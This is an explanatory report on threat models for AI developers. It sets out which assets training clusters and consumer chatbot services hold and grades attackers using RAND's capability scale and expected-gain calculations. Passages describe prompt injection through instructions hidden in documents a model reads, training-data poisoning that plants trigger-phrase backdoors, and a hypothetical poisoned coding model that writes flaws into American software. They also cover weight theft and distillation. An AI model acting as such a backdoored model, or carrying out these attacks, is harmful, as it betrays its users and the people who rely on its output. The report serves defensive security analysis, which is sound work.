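# Who attacks AI training infrastructure and who attacks consumer AI services

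## What training infrastructure and consumer AI services contain

A company that develops large AI models trains them by running text, images and code through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also sells the use of finished models through chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. *Training infrastructure* means the chips, networks, buildings, code and data pipelines used to create a model. *Serving infrastructure* means the machines that run the finished model to answer users' requests. The *consumer service* is the public-facing part, made up of the application, its accounts and stored conversations, and the API.

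An attacker is any person, group, state or AI agent that acts against a system without authority. Anyone who defends an AI company, or judges its defences, needs a threat model, which is a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. The inventory of what each system contains comes first, because attackers' choice of target depends on what they can take or break.

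People use the phrase "AI attack" for both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI as a tool. A thief who copies a model from a developer's servers attacks an AI system, while a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails to a bank's customers uses AI to attack the bank. NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates the two in its preliminary draft *Cyber AI Profile*, adds a third area for AI in cyber defence, and draws all three as overlapping circles. An AI developer's threat model concerns attacks on AI systems. If the fraudster steals a stranger's chatbot account to write the emails, the theft is an attack on an AI service, but the emails are not. A burglar who uses an AI tool to break into an AI laboratory also falls within the threat model, because the laboratory is the target.

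### From raw data to model weights

Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI specialists about protecting models from theft. Much of the raw material is therefore not secret. The developer alone holds its selected and cleaned version of the data, plus any private or licensed material it has added. Scraping also lets outsiders affect this stage of training without breaking into any system, because anyone who can publish a web page can put text where the developer's collection software may pick it up.

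During training, software shows the model one stretch of data after another. For each stretch, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce it. When training ends, those numbers, the *model weights*, hold the model's abilities. They are stored as files. In 2024, RAND put the largest models' weights in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

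The weights are valuable because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that someone who steals the files avoids. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the files. The only other requirement is chips to run the model, and RAND estimated the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are from 2024, and the costs of training and running models have both changed since, but no plausible change would close a gap that large.

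Training clusters also hold algorithmic secrets worth stealing. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) lists these alongside unreleased weights but ranks the weights first. The clusters also contain credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in) and the automated pipelines that build and install software across the cluster. An attacker who controls a pipeline can install their own code on many machines at once.

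*Algorithmic insights*, the know-how behind a model's design and training, are harder to guard than the weights. RAND argues this about architecture in particular, because it is a small amount of information, many researchers and engineers need it for their daily work, and one of them can memorize it and leave. Moving terabytes of weights takes time and bandwidth, which gives a defender a chance to detect the theft.

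OpenAI said in 2024 that its researchers connected through a private network, needed approval from more than one person to open the storage that held weights, and lost that permission after a set period. It also said the cluster could send data only to listed internet addresses. These are the company's own claims, and it qualified its list of protections for weights with the word "may" and said that research sometimes requires exceptions to the rules. OpenAI had built the environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so some of Microsoft's engineers and technicians also worked close to it. An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access of this sort who misuses it, alone or for an outside party.

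### From weights to the public application

When a model is ready for release, the developer copies its weights to serving machines. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that weights, unlike a cryptocurrency reserve or the master keys that underpin web security, can't stay permanently offline. They are useful only on a machine that answers requests, and that machine has to decrypt them first.

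When a user sends a question, the application receives it, the service checks the account and whether the user has paid, and a serving machine runs the model and returns an answer. The service then usually stores the exchange so that the user can come back to it. The account database holds names, email addresses and billing details. The conversation store holds whatever people typed or uploaded, which can include medical worries, company source code and draft contracts. The serving machine holds the model's weights, or part of them if several machines run the model together, and briefly holds the question and answer.

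Anyone with an internet connection can reach the outermost layer, by design. Only the developer's staff and the cloud operator's engineers should be able to reach the machines behind it. Paying customers hold API keys, which are strings of characters that identify them, and anyone who gets hold of a key can run up that customer's bill. This is a form of *compute hijacking*, the use of someone else's AI chips or paid model access without permission.

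### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists sort attacks by the property the attacker violates. OECD, summarising NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists availability, integrity and privacy. In other words, an attacker can interrupt a system, corrupt it, or learn what its owner wants to keep secret. Vassilev, in a presentation on NIST's website, describes the privacy category as learning information about training data. That description is too narrow for a threat model that must also cover weights and conversations, so "loss of secrecy" is the better term.

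At a training cluster, loss of secrecy means that someone has copied unreleased weights, code or research results. The owner still has the originals, so nothing looks wrong, and the copies can't be recalled. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The secrets in a chatbot service mostly belong to its users. A breach there does minor harm to many people and serious harm to a few, while the developer's technology may be untouched.

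An attacker can corrupt a training run through its data, code or weights. The resulting model might behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. Attackers more often corrupt a chatbot through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on a user's behalf. Prompt injection usually affects the sessions in which the model reads that material, while a flaw in the weights reaches every user of the model.

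A short interruption does limited harm to a training run, because developers save copies of the half-trained weights as they go and can resume from the last one. Some developers pause training on purpose. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic trained on some of Amazon's chips in the evening and stopped during the day, when users needed the capacity. Losing a whole site is far more serious, since a replacement takes a year or more to build. For a consumer service, even a few hours of interruption matter, because users notice at once. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes an example from ordinary cloud computing, a five-hour Amazon outage in 2021 that cost the company $34 million in revenue. Faulty network devices caused that outage, but an attacker who flooded a service with traffic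 would be trying to achieve the same effect.

*Sabotage* covers deliberate corruption, slowing and interruption. Compute hijacking does not fit this scheme well, because the hijacker may not copy or break anything, but the owner still loses money and capacity.

### Where the two targets overlap

AI training and consumer chatbots share model weights, buildings and sometimes landlords.

Once a model is on sale, its weights are stored on serving machines as well as in research storage, and OpenAI names both as places from which an attacker might steal them. Even perfect security on the training cluster would leave a released model's weights exposed wherever the model runs. Only the weights of unreleased models are held solely on the research side.

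Training and consumer services also share buildings. In July 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running early training and serving work side by side, according to the company's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). OpenAI later trained GPT-5.5 there, on Oracle's cloud, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Press coverage tends to treat clusters like Project Rainier, the Amazon cluster that Anthropic uses, as training machines, but most of Rainier's chips were serving users when Albergotti wrote about it. Lee divides AI data centres into training sites, which companies build in remote places near power plants, and inference sites, which run finished models nearer to cities. This is generally true, but Lee gives Indiana as an example of a remote location, and part of Rainier is there.

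The developer using a data centre may not own its chips. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, a rival developer, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of the larger site nearby. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a break-in at one tenant of a shared cloud must not expose another tenant's weights, and that the provider's own engineers must not be able to read them. This was a goal that needed new engineering, and arrangements like those in Memphis make it more pressing.

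The last overlap is the model's abilities, which paying customers can use through the API, subject to the developer's filters and usage limits. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model to imitate the original, a practice called *distillation*, which some companies have pursued at scale without permission. The rival gains some of the original's abilities without breaking in or seeing the weights. For a rival that wants those abilities cheaply, the consumer service may be a better target than the training cluster.

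### Fixed sites and a spread-out service

The two targets still look very different physically. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracks 99 AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. The largest, Colossus 2, draws 1.246 gigawatts.

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had seven working buildings and nearly 500,000 chips in operation in October 2025. By October 2026 it had eighteen working buildings, and its power had risen from 398 to 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene site has 824 megawatts across eight buildings, roughly the average electricity demand of San Diego. The site has 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips in addition to older chips, according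 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. These figures are estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about one in five of its power figures is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Epoch's methods matter as much to a defender as its totals, because a hostile state with its own satellites can do the same or better. Epoch's analysts judged which buildings were in operation by looking for finished roofs, installed generators and cooling units, and at Abilene by counting the cars parked outside. Images from above don't show which model is running inside, or whether the chips are training it or serving it. Knowing a site's location is therefore much more useful for damaging it than for copying its files.

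A consumer AI service does not run from a single site. Amazon says that more than 100,000 customers run Claude models on its cloud, and it is expanding serving capacity in Asia and Europe. If one site fails, its traffic can move to others that have spare capacity. But each additional site holds another copy of the model weights that must be guarded, and an attacker might find a password or an API key on any customer's laptop.

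### The assets side by side

RAND's five grades of attacker and five matching levels of defence cover only model weights, so a threat model based on them alone would omit most of the assets in the table below. Exposure in the table is a judgement about how many people and machines can reach each asset.

| Asset | Where it sits | Exposure | Theft would mean | Corruption would mean | Loss would mean |
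|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Research storage at training sites | Low to medium: approved staff, some cloud engineers | A rival or state has the model before its release | A hidden flaw in the future product | Days to months of repeated training, depending on backups |
| Released weights | Serving machines in every region, plus research storage | Medium: many copies, though the public can only send requests | The thief runs the model without filters or monitoring | Altered behaviour for every user | An outage until the developer restores a copy |
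| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, staff's heads | High among staff, low for strangers | A rival saves years of research | Misleading experimental results | Little, while the staff remain |
| Training data | Public web, data sellers, research storage | High at the public source, lower in storage | Exposure of private or licensed material | Hidden flaws in the model | Delay while the developer collects it again |
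| Credentials and software pipelines | Research and serving environments | Medium: staff and software suppliers | A way in to the other assets | The attacker's code on many machines | A halt to research or releases |
| Chips, power and cooling | Data centres at known addresses | Location public, entry restricted | Hijacked computing time | Faulty calculations, damaged equipment | A year or more to replace a site |
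| Accounts and API keys | Account databases, customers' devices | High: each customer guards their own | Fraud, and bills for the customer | An attacker acts in the user's name | Users locked out |
| Conversations and uploaded files | Conversation storage, customers' devices | High: one stolen password opens one history | Exposure of private and business secrets | False records, planted instructions | Loss of users' work |
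| The model's abilities | Open to customers through the application and API | Very high by design | Distillation into a rival model | Answers that follow an attacker's instructions | An outage that users notice at once |

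## Rating attackers by capability

An AI developer's threat model has to grade attackers by what they can do, because defences that stop a teenager who guesses passwords will barely slow an intelligence agency with a thousand specialists. RAND published a scale for this in its 2024 study of model theft, and RAND researchers reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

### The five grades

RAND grades operations (campaigns against a particular target) rather than people or organisations. An operation's *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5, depends on how many people take part, how skilled they are, how long they work, how much they can spend, and what tools and access they start with. Each row of the table gives a rough upper limit for its grade.

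| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
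| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals; or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has significant access | Well-known crime groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
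| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

A level's definition takes precedence over its title, because one group can run operations at different levels. A capable gang that sends the same malicious email to everyone is running an OC2 operation, but if it spends months on a single company, the operation is OC3. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so an AI developer might face a state's routine operations for years without ever facing its best operators.

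The budgets understate what states spend. Ten million dollars for 100 people working for a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover salaries in a rich country. RAND points out that states build tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs far less than the capability behind it.

### How RAND scored the methods of theft

RAND's 32 interviewees included 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and only two specialised in insider threats.

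The researchers used the interviews and published cases to compile 38 methods of stealing weights in nine categories, which range from running unauthorised code and abusing passwords to bribery and physical break-ins. They included a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

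For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the experts then judged how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Each score is what the researchers saw as the centre of opinion rather than a true average, because most experts commented on a minority of the methods and some offered remarks instead of numbers. The researchers also overruled anyone who called a method infeasible for a grade of attacker that had already used it.

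| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading secrets from signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
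| Military takeover of a site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. If a method is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if they are still several steps away. Taking over a receptionist's laptop counts only if the attacker can use it to get further, such as into the research network. The rating of 5 for social engineering therefore means that a crime group has a good chance of completing one useful step, not that it has a good chance of stealing a leading model.

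RAND is inconsistent about which attacker's chance it is estimating. A note under the score table describes an arbitrary attacker within the grade, but the accompanying explanation describes the one who is best at the method. The difference matters most for OC3, because that grade includes both crime groups and disgruntled engineers, who have little in common.

Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the table's 38 methods, OC2 attackers on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all 38. The biggest increase is between the lone professional (OC2) and the organised group or insider (OC3). States mostly add reliability. OC3 attackers reach the top score on two methods, OC4 operations on nine and OC5 operations on twenty.

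### What only states can do

RAND counts eight methods in its text that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while its score table contains nine. Military takeover may explain the difference, since it scores 1 even for OC4.

Four of the nine involve reaching the machines by force or stealth: evading entry controls, defeating tamper-resistant hardware, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Two work through people and institutions, by placing a spy among the company's recruits or by using leverage over the organisation. The other three are technical. An attacker can plant a weakness in a security product or standard, read secrets from the signals equipment gives off, or reconstruct a model's weights from its answers.

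Most of these methods require things that an ordinary criminal can't easily buy, such as trained spies, legal cover or soldiers. They make sense only against a target, such as unreleased weights, that is worth the trouble and can't be reached more easily. Social engineering and exposed passwords matter much more for accounts and API keys, since an attacker can read a stranger's chat history if the stranger has reused a leaked password. Even amateurs score 3 on both methods. Those scores measure progress towards weights inside a company, so they are only a rough guide to attacks on customers, many of whom have weaker defences.

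Weights are also at risk from attackers other than states, however. The nine state methods matter only after a developer has blocked the other 29. With 13 of those 29, an OC3 attacker facing average defences has at least a 60 percent chance of getting a step closer to stealing the weights.

### Many weak attempts and one strong one

A score describes one operation, and the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

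1 − (1 − p)^n

If thirty attackers each have a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45 percent. A single attacker with a 45 percent chance would score a 3 on RAND's scale. Thirty attackers who each earn the lowest possible score can therefore be as dangerous as one attacker in the middle of the range.

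The lowest score, 1, also covers a very wide range of success rates. It includes attempts with a 0.1 percent chance of success and attempts with a 20 percent chance. Over thirty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 3 percent at the lower rate and 99.9 percent at the higher one. A defender who reads a 1 as "impossible" could be badly wrong about a target that many people attack.

For thirty amateurs with similar tools, 45 percent is probably too high, because the formula is valid only if their attempts are independent. If all thirty download the same tool and aim it at the same flaw, they all fail when the company has fixed that flaw, so the chance that any of them succeeds stays near 2 percent. Defenders and attackers also learn from failed attempts, which changes the odds for later ones.

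A theft usually takes several steps, and each one lowers the odds of success. Over five steps, an attacker with a 90 percent chance at each succeeds 59 percent of the time, while one with a 50 percent chance succeeds 3 percent of the time. Thefts with many steps therefore favour skilled attackers much more than scores for a single step suggest.

Training infrastructure and consumer accounts face different attackers in large part because attacks on them take different numbers of steps. Reaching weights in well-guarded research storage takes many steps, so extra amateurs add little to the threat. An account can be compromised in one step, so the number of attackers matters a great deal.

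Defenders also have to calculate risk differently for the two targets. For model weights, they need to know the chance of at least one successful theft, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. For a service with millions of accounts, at least one success is practically certain, so the useful figure is the expected number of losses, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds. A million attempts, each with a 0.01 percent chance of success, would yield about a hundred stolen accounts.

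### Where a single scale misleads

RAND acknowledges that funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access are separate, and that it combined them to make attackers roughly comparable. This works for organisations that are stronger or weaker in every respect, but works badly for those that are strong in some respects and weak in others. A rival AI developer, for example, may have billions of dollars and better AI researchers than any spy agency, but no ability to break into buildings or intercept communications.

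Distillation takes model-training skills that an AI company has and most spy agencies presumably lack. RAND nevertheless scored it by the general grades, with a 2 for OC4 and a 3 for OC5. Riley (2026) reported in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that Anthropic had accused seven Chinese AI labs of illicitly distilling its Claude models. Those labs' place on the general scale is a poor guide to how well they can distill a model.

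Insiders, by contrast, have little money but a great deal of access. RAND put them in OC3 alongside crime groups because defending against each costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The shared grade is useful for budgeting, but a threat model should list insiders and crime groups separately.

RAND also defines each grade to include the capacities of all lower grades. Taken literally, this gives every OC4 operation the access of a senior researcher who has turned against the company. RAND's own scores contradict this. A state running an OC4 operation would still have to gain that access, and RAND gives it a 40 to 60 percent chance of placing a spy among job candidates and a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery.

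The scores apply only to theft. RAND left out the poisoning of training data, most prompt injection, and attacks that corrupt or interrupt a model. An armed break-in scores 1 for the lowest three grades as a way of getting towards the weights. Someone who only wants to start a fire or cut a cable has a much easier job, because they don't need to find the right files or carry them away. A person who rates OC1 for theft could therefore be a serious danger to a building, and its owner could not tell this from the scores.

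RAND warned that its assessments may underestimate attackers, mainly the strongest ones. Some attack methods are probably unknown to the experts, and new ones will appear. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret. Model weights would be significantly harder to protect if the developer's own government were willing to hack or raid companies on its soil.

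The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers, eavesdropping and physical attacks. They were especially divided over reading secrets from equipment's signals and over who has ready access to large numbers of unknown software flaws. Seven of the nine state methods fall into the disputed categories. The line between criminals and states, which determines whether a developer needs its most expensive defences, therefore depends on some of the least certain scores.

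### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The 2024 scores concern files that run to terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five grades but applies them to know-how instead. It draws on consultations with 20 experts, ten in person at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely, and on longer interviews with eight experts.

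Their catalogue has 44 methods of attack, 38 of which they describe as inherited from the study of weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- obtaining it from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The old and new lists don't match row by row. For example, seduction appears only in the new list, and password guessing only in the old one.

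The experts considered several attack routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees and compromised software that the developer builds on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to the defender's mistakes, since none of these routes requires much technical skill.

The compromise of outside software is the surprising item on that list, because the equivalent method scored 1 for amateurs in 2024. Attackers may have changed, or the difference may come from the asset, since know-how is stored on many more laptops than weights are. The rating procedure also changed. In the later study, experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. Tampering with hardware remained much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

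Workshop participants worried most about human sources. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A state can organise a search for such conversations, but an amateur may also overhear one by chance, so the grades separate attackers less sharply for know-how than for weights.

The researchers also define five insight security levels, one for each grade of attacker, which add to the protection a developer already gives its weights. The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but split by profession at the top. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing or shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered such measures essential against states. Public evidence can't settle whether former intelligence officers know about attacks that others have never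 seen or are quicker to expect them.

### What AI does to the grades

All five definitions count people, time and dollars, which are weaker measures of capability if software can do the work of a team. In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The report covers operations that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

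The headline of Riley's article described this as lone operators running "state-level" campaigns, a phrase that is not Anthropic's. The company's best-supported claim is the narrower one that individuals and small groups attacked many victims at once, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But Anthropic also writes that AI gives non-state attackers capabilities that only states used to have, which is nearly as strong a claim as the headline's.

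The strongest case concerns one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to the targeted movement.

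Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two undergraduates ran AI agents that searched network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. RAND had estimated that an OC2 attacker had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and using an unknown flaw, an estimate that looks out of date if even a few of the group's discoveries are real.

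A Russian espionage operation in the report is evidence that states are becoming faster too. Its operators, who probably already had state backing, used AI to detect when security products had recognised their malware and to rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Because states are also improving, small attackers can improve greatly without catching up with them.

These cases are limited evidence. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. It can describe only the attackers it caught using its models. It also offers no measured comparison with the same attackers working without AI, so its claim about how many operators they would have needed is a company's judgement of its own product. The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and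 decided how to profit.

The victims' defences matter as well, because political parties and online retailers don't guard their data as closely as a careful AI developer guards its weights. The closest thing to a test of stronger defences came when a Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed.

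RAND's grades can still apply despite these changes, because they are comparisons. An OC3 operation is one comparable to the work of ten professionals over several months, so a lone activist whose AI agents do that much work has run an OC3 operation. But analysts can no longer guess the grade from the attacker's identity or headcount. Anthropic makes the converse point that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication. Budgets have also become less informative. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so other people paid for the AI.

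An earlier study by Anthropic suggests that orchestration is a better sign of capability than technical skill. Orchestration here means getting AI systems to carry out and coordinate the many steps of an operation. The study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers.

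AI affects both terms of the repeated-attempts formula, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the number of attempts. Suppose it raises each of the thirty amateurs' chance of success from 2 to 5 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 45 to 79 percent. If cheaper attacks also double the number of attempts, that chance reaches 95 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why AI-assisted attackers are likely to compromise consumer accounts and API keys first, since they can often take them in one step.

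AI helps much less with the methods that distinguish states from other attackers. It can't give criminals legal cover, access to a telephone network or a trained spy on the developer's staff. A threat model can therefore keep RAND's grades if it dates them and rates each attacker separately on digital work, physical and human reach, and existing access. The French-speaking activist would rate about OC3 for digital work and perhaps OC1 for physical reach, with no inside access. A disgruntled engineer might rate OC1 for both digital work and reach but already have access to the storage that holds the weights.

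## Estimating what each attacker would gain

The French-speaking activist had found a new flaw in WordPress, which runs websites of every kind, but chose to attack political and media organisations, rather than shops or banks, for political reasons. Because skill alone doesn't explain that choice, a threat model also needs an estimate of what each attacker wants and how much each asset would contribute to it.

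### Intent and targeting

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) rates attackers separately on capability, intent and targeting. Intent combines the harm an attacker seeks with how much they care about staying hidden. Targeting is how narrowly and persistently they pursue particular victims.

| Rating | Intent: what the attacker seeks | Targeting: how the attacker picks victims |
|---|---|---|
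| Very low | To take over, disrupt or deface computing resources, without worrying about detection | May have no particular organisation in mind |
| Low | To obtain sensitive information, or to take over or disrupt resources, without worrying about detection | Uses public information to look for opportunities within a class of valuable organisations |
| Moderate | To obtain or change specific sensitive information, or to take over or disrupt resources, from a foothold inside and with some care to stay hidden | Uses public information to pursue specific valuable organisations persistently |
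| High | To impede critical parts of the organisation's core work, or to get into a position to do so, with great care to stay hidden | Scouts a specific organisation and pursues it persistently, including its key staff |
| Very high | To cripple or destroy the organisation's core work, staying hidden only as far as that goal requires | Also learns from earlier attacks, and pursues suppliers and partners |

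By these definitions, a political party would probably rate the activist moderate on all three scales, but an AI developer would rate the activist differently. To the developer, the activist was a moderately capable attacker who relied on stolen API keys and wanted computing resources. If any valid key would have worked for the activist, the targeting was very low. The activist had no evident interest in the model's weights.

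NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on all three ratings but gives no rule for combining them. Averaging them is a poor choice. On the guide's numerical scale of 0 to 10, an intelligence agency rated 10 for capability and 0 for targeting would average 5, although it may never have singled out the company.

The Cyber Prep method from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, instead combines a typical attacker and a typical goal in each threat level. The top level pairs a state's military with the aim of destroying an organisation's ability to work, and the level below pairs a professional intelligence service with the theft of valuable information. Like RAND's grades, this single scale has no natural place for an amateur arsonist or for a state that only wants a cheap copy of a chatbot.

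NIST's separate scales handle both cases, but its intent scale ranks theft below sabotage. A spy who copies unreleased weights rates only moderate for intent, the same as a gang that copies customer records, though the theft of the weights could be the worst loss the developer ever suffers. The scale also doesn't identify which asset each attacker wants.

### Six goals and the assets that serve them

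| Goal | Assets that serve it best | Where they mostly sit |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire the technology | Weights, algorithmic insights, the model's abilities (through distillation) | Training infrastructure, serving machines and the API |
| Slow a rival | Training runs, research code, chips, power and cooling | Training infrastructure |
| Make money | Customer databases, business secrets that the owner will pay to protect | Consumer service |
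| Spy on users | Conversations, uploaded files, accounts | Consumer service |
| Hijack compute | API keys, paid accounts, cloud credentials | Consumer service and customers' devices |
| Protest | Whatever the public will notice: the application, a data centre, company offices | Either |

A state may have the first two goals at once. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the strongest state operations, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect states to have strong incentives to acquire the most capable models or to stop rivals from acquiring them. But the two goals can conflict. A state secretly copying a rival's research gains more if the rival's cluster keeps running, and sabotage could cut off its access to new research or lead investigators to discover the spying.

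Attackers' goals also correspond less closely to the assets they attack than the table suggests, because an attacker can tamper with a model's training in order to target its users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical operation in which Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of an American coding model. The model then writes subtle flaws into software whenever it detects signs of an American project, and the officers use those flaws to break into banks and government agencies.

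Criminals have less reason to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne do not list them among the likely tamperers, because tampering pays badly compared with ransomware or stealing data or weights. They consider one exception, in which an attacker biases a model that investors rely on and trades ahead of its advice, but judge it too uncertain and too much work for the money.

### The expected-gain formula

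That judgement about criminals is an informal version of a calculation that economists have long applied to crime. Gary Becker argued that a useful theory of criminal behaviour needs no special account of psychological defects and can extend the ordinary economic analysis of choice. For an attack on an AI company, the calculation can be as simple as this:

expected gain = pV − C − qL

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment, and L is the size of the punishment in money. The result is an average over many attempts, and a single attempt might bring in all of V or nothing.

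V is the attacker's benefit, which can differ greatly from the victim's loss. A data breach might cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers while the thief earns $3 million, and only the $3 million attracts the thief. An attacker who wants to slow a rival, however, benefits from the victim's loss itself.

Here p is the chance that an attacker completes the whole operation, from the first step to the finished theft. It is therefore much lower than RAND's feasibility scores, in which a single useful step counts as success.

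The numbers in the next table are invented and don't yet account for punishment. The first attacker is an extortion gang, and the second is a state-backed group that wants the technology.

| Attacker and target | p | V | C | pV − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang, customer database | 0.05 | $3 million | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Gang, model weights | 0.001 | $5 million | $500,000 | −$495,000 |
| State, model weights | 0.1 | $1 billion | $20 million | $80 million |
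| State, distillation | 0.9 | $200 million | $10 million | $170 million |

With these inputs, the gang targets the database and the state distils the model. The state would also profit from stealing the weights, but distillation is cheaper and far more likely to work.

The same weights are worth $1 billion to the state and $5 million to the gang because the gang can't use them to build a competing industry and would have to find a buyer or demand a ransom. If a state offered the gang $100 million, an attempt would still lose money on average if the success rate were 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, it would make an average profit of $500,000. A criminal group with a rich customer and somewhat better skills can therefore pick the same targets as a state.

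The gang's position improves further if it can use the same break-in method repeatedly. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled thieves who find an unreported flaw in widely used software and rob one victim after another. Each theft carries some chance, d, that defenders discover the flaw and fix it. The first theft always takes place, the second takes place with probability 1 − d, the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. These terms add up to 1/d, so if all the victims are alike, the flaw is worth

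(pV − qL) / d

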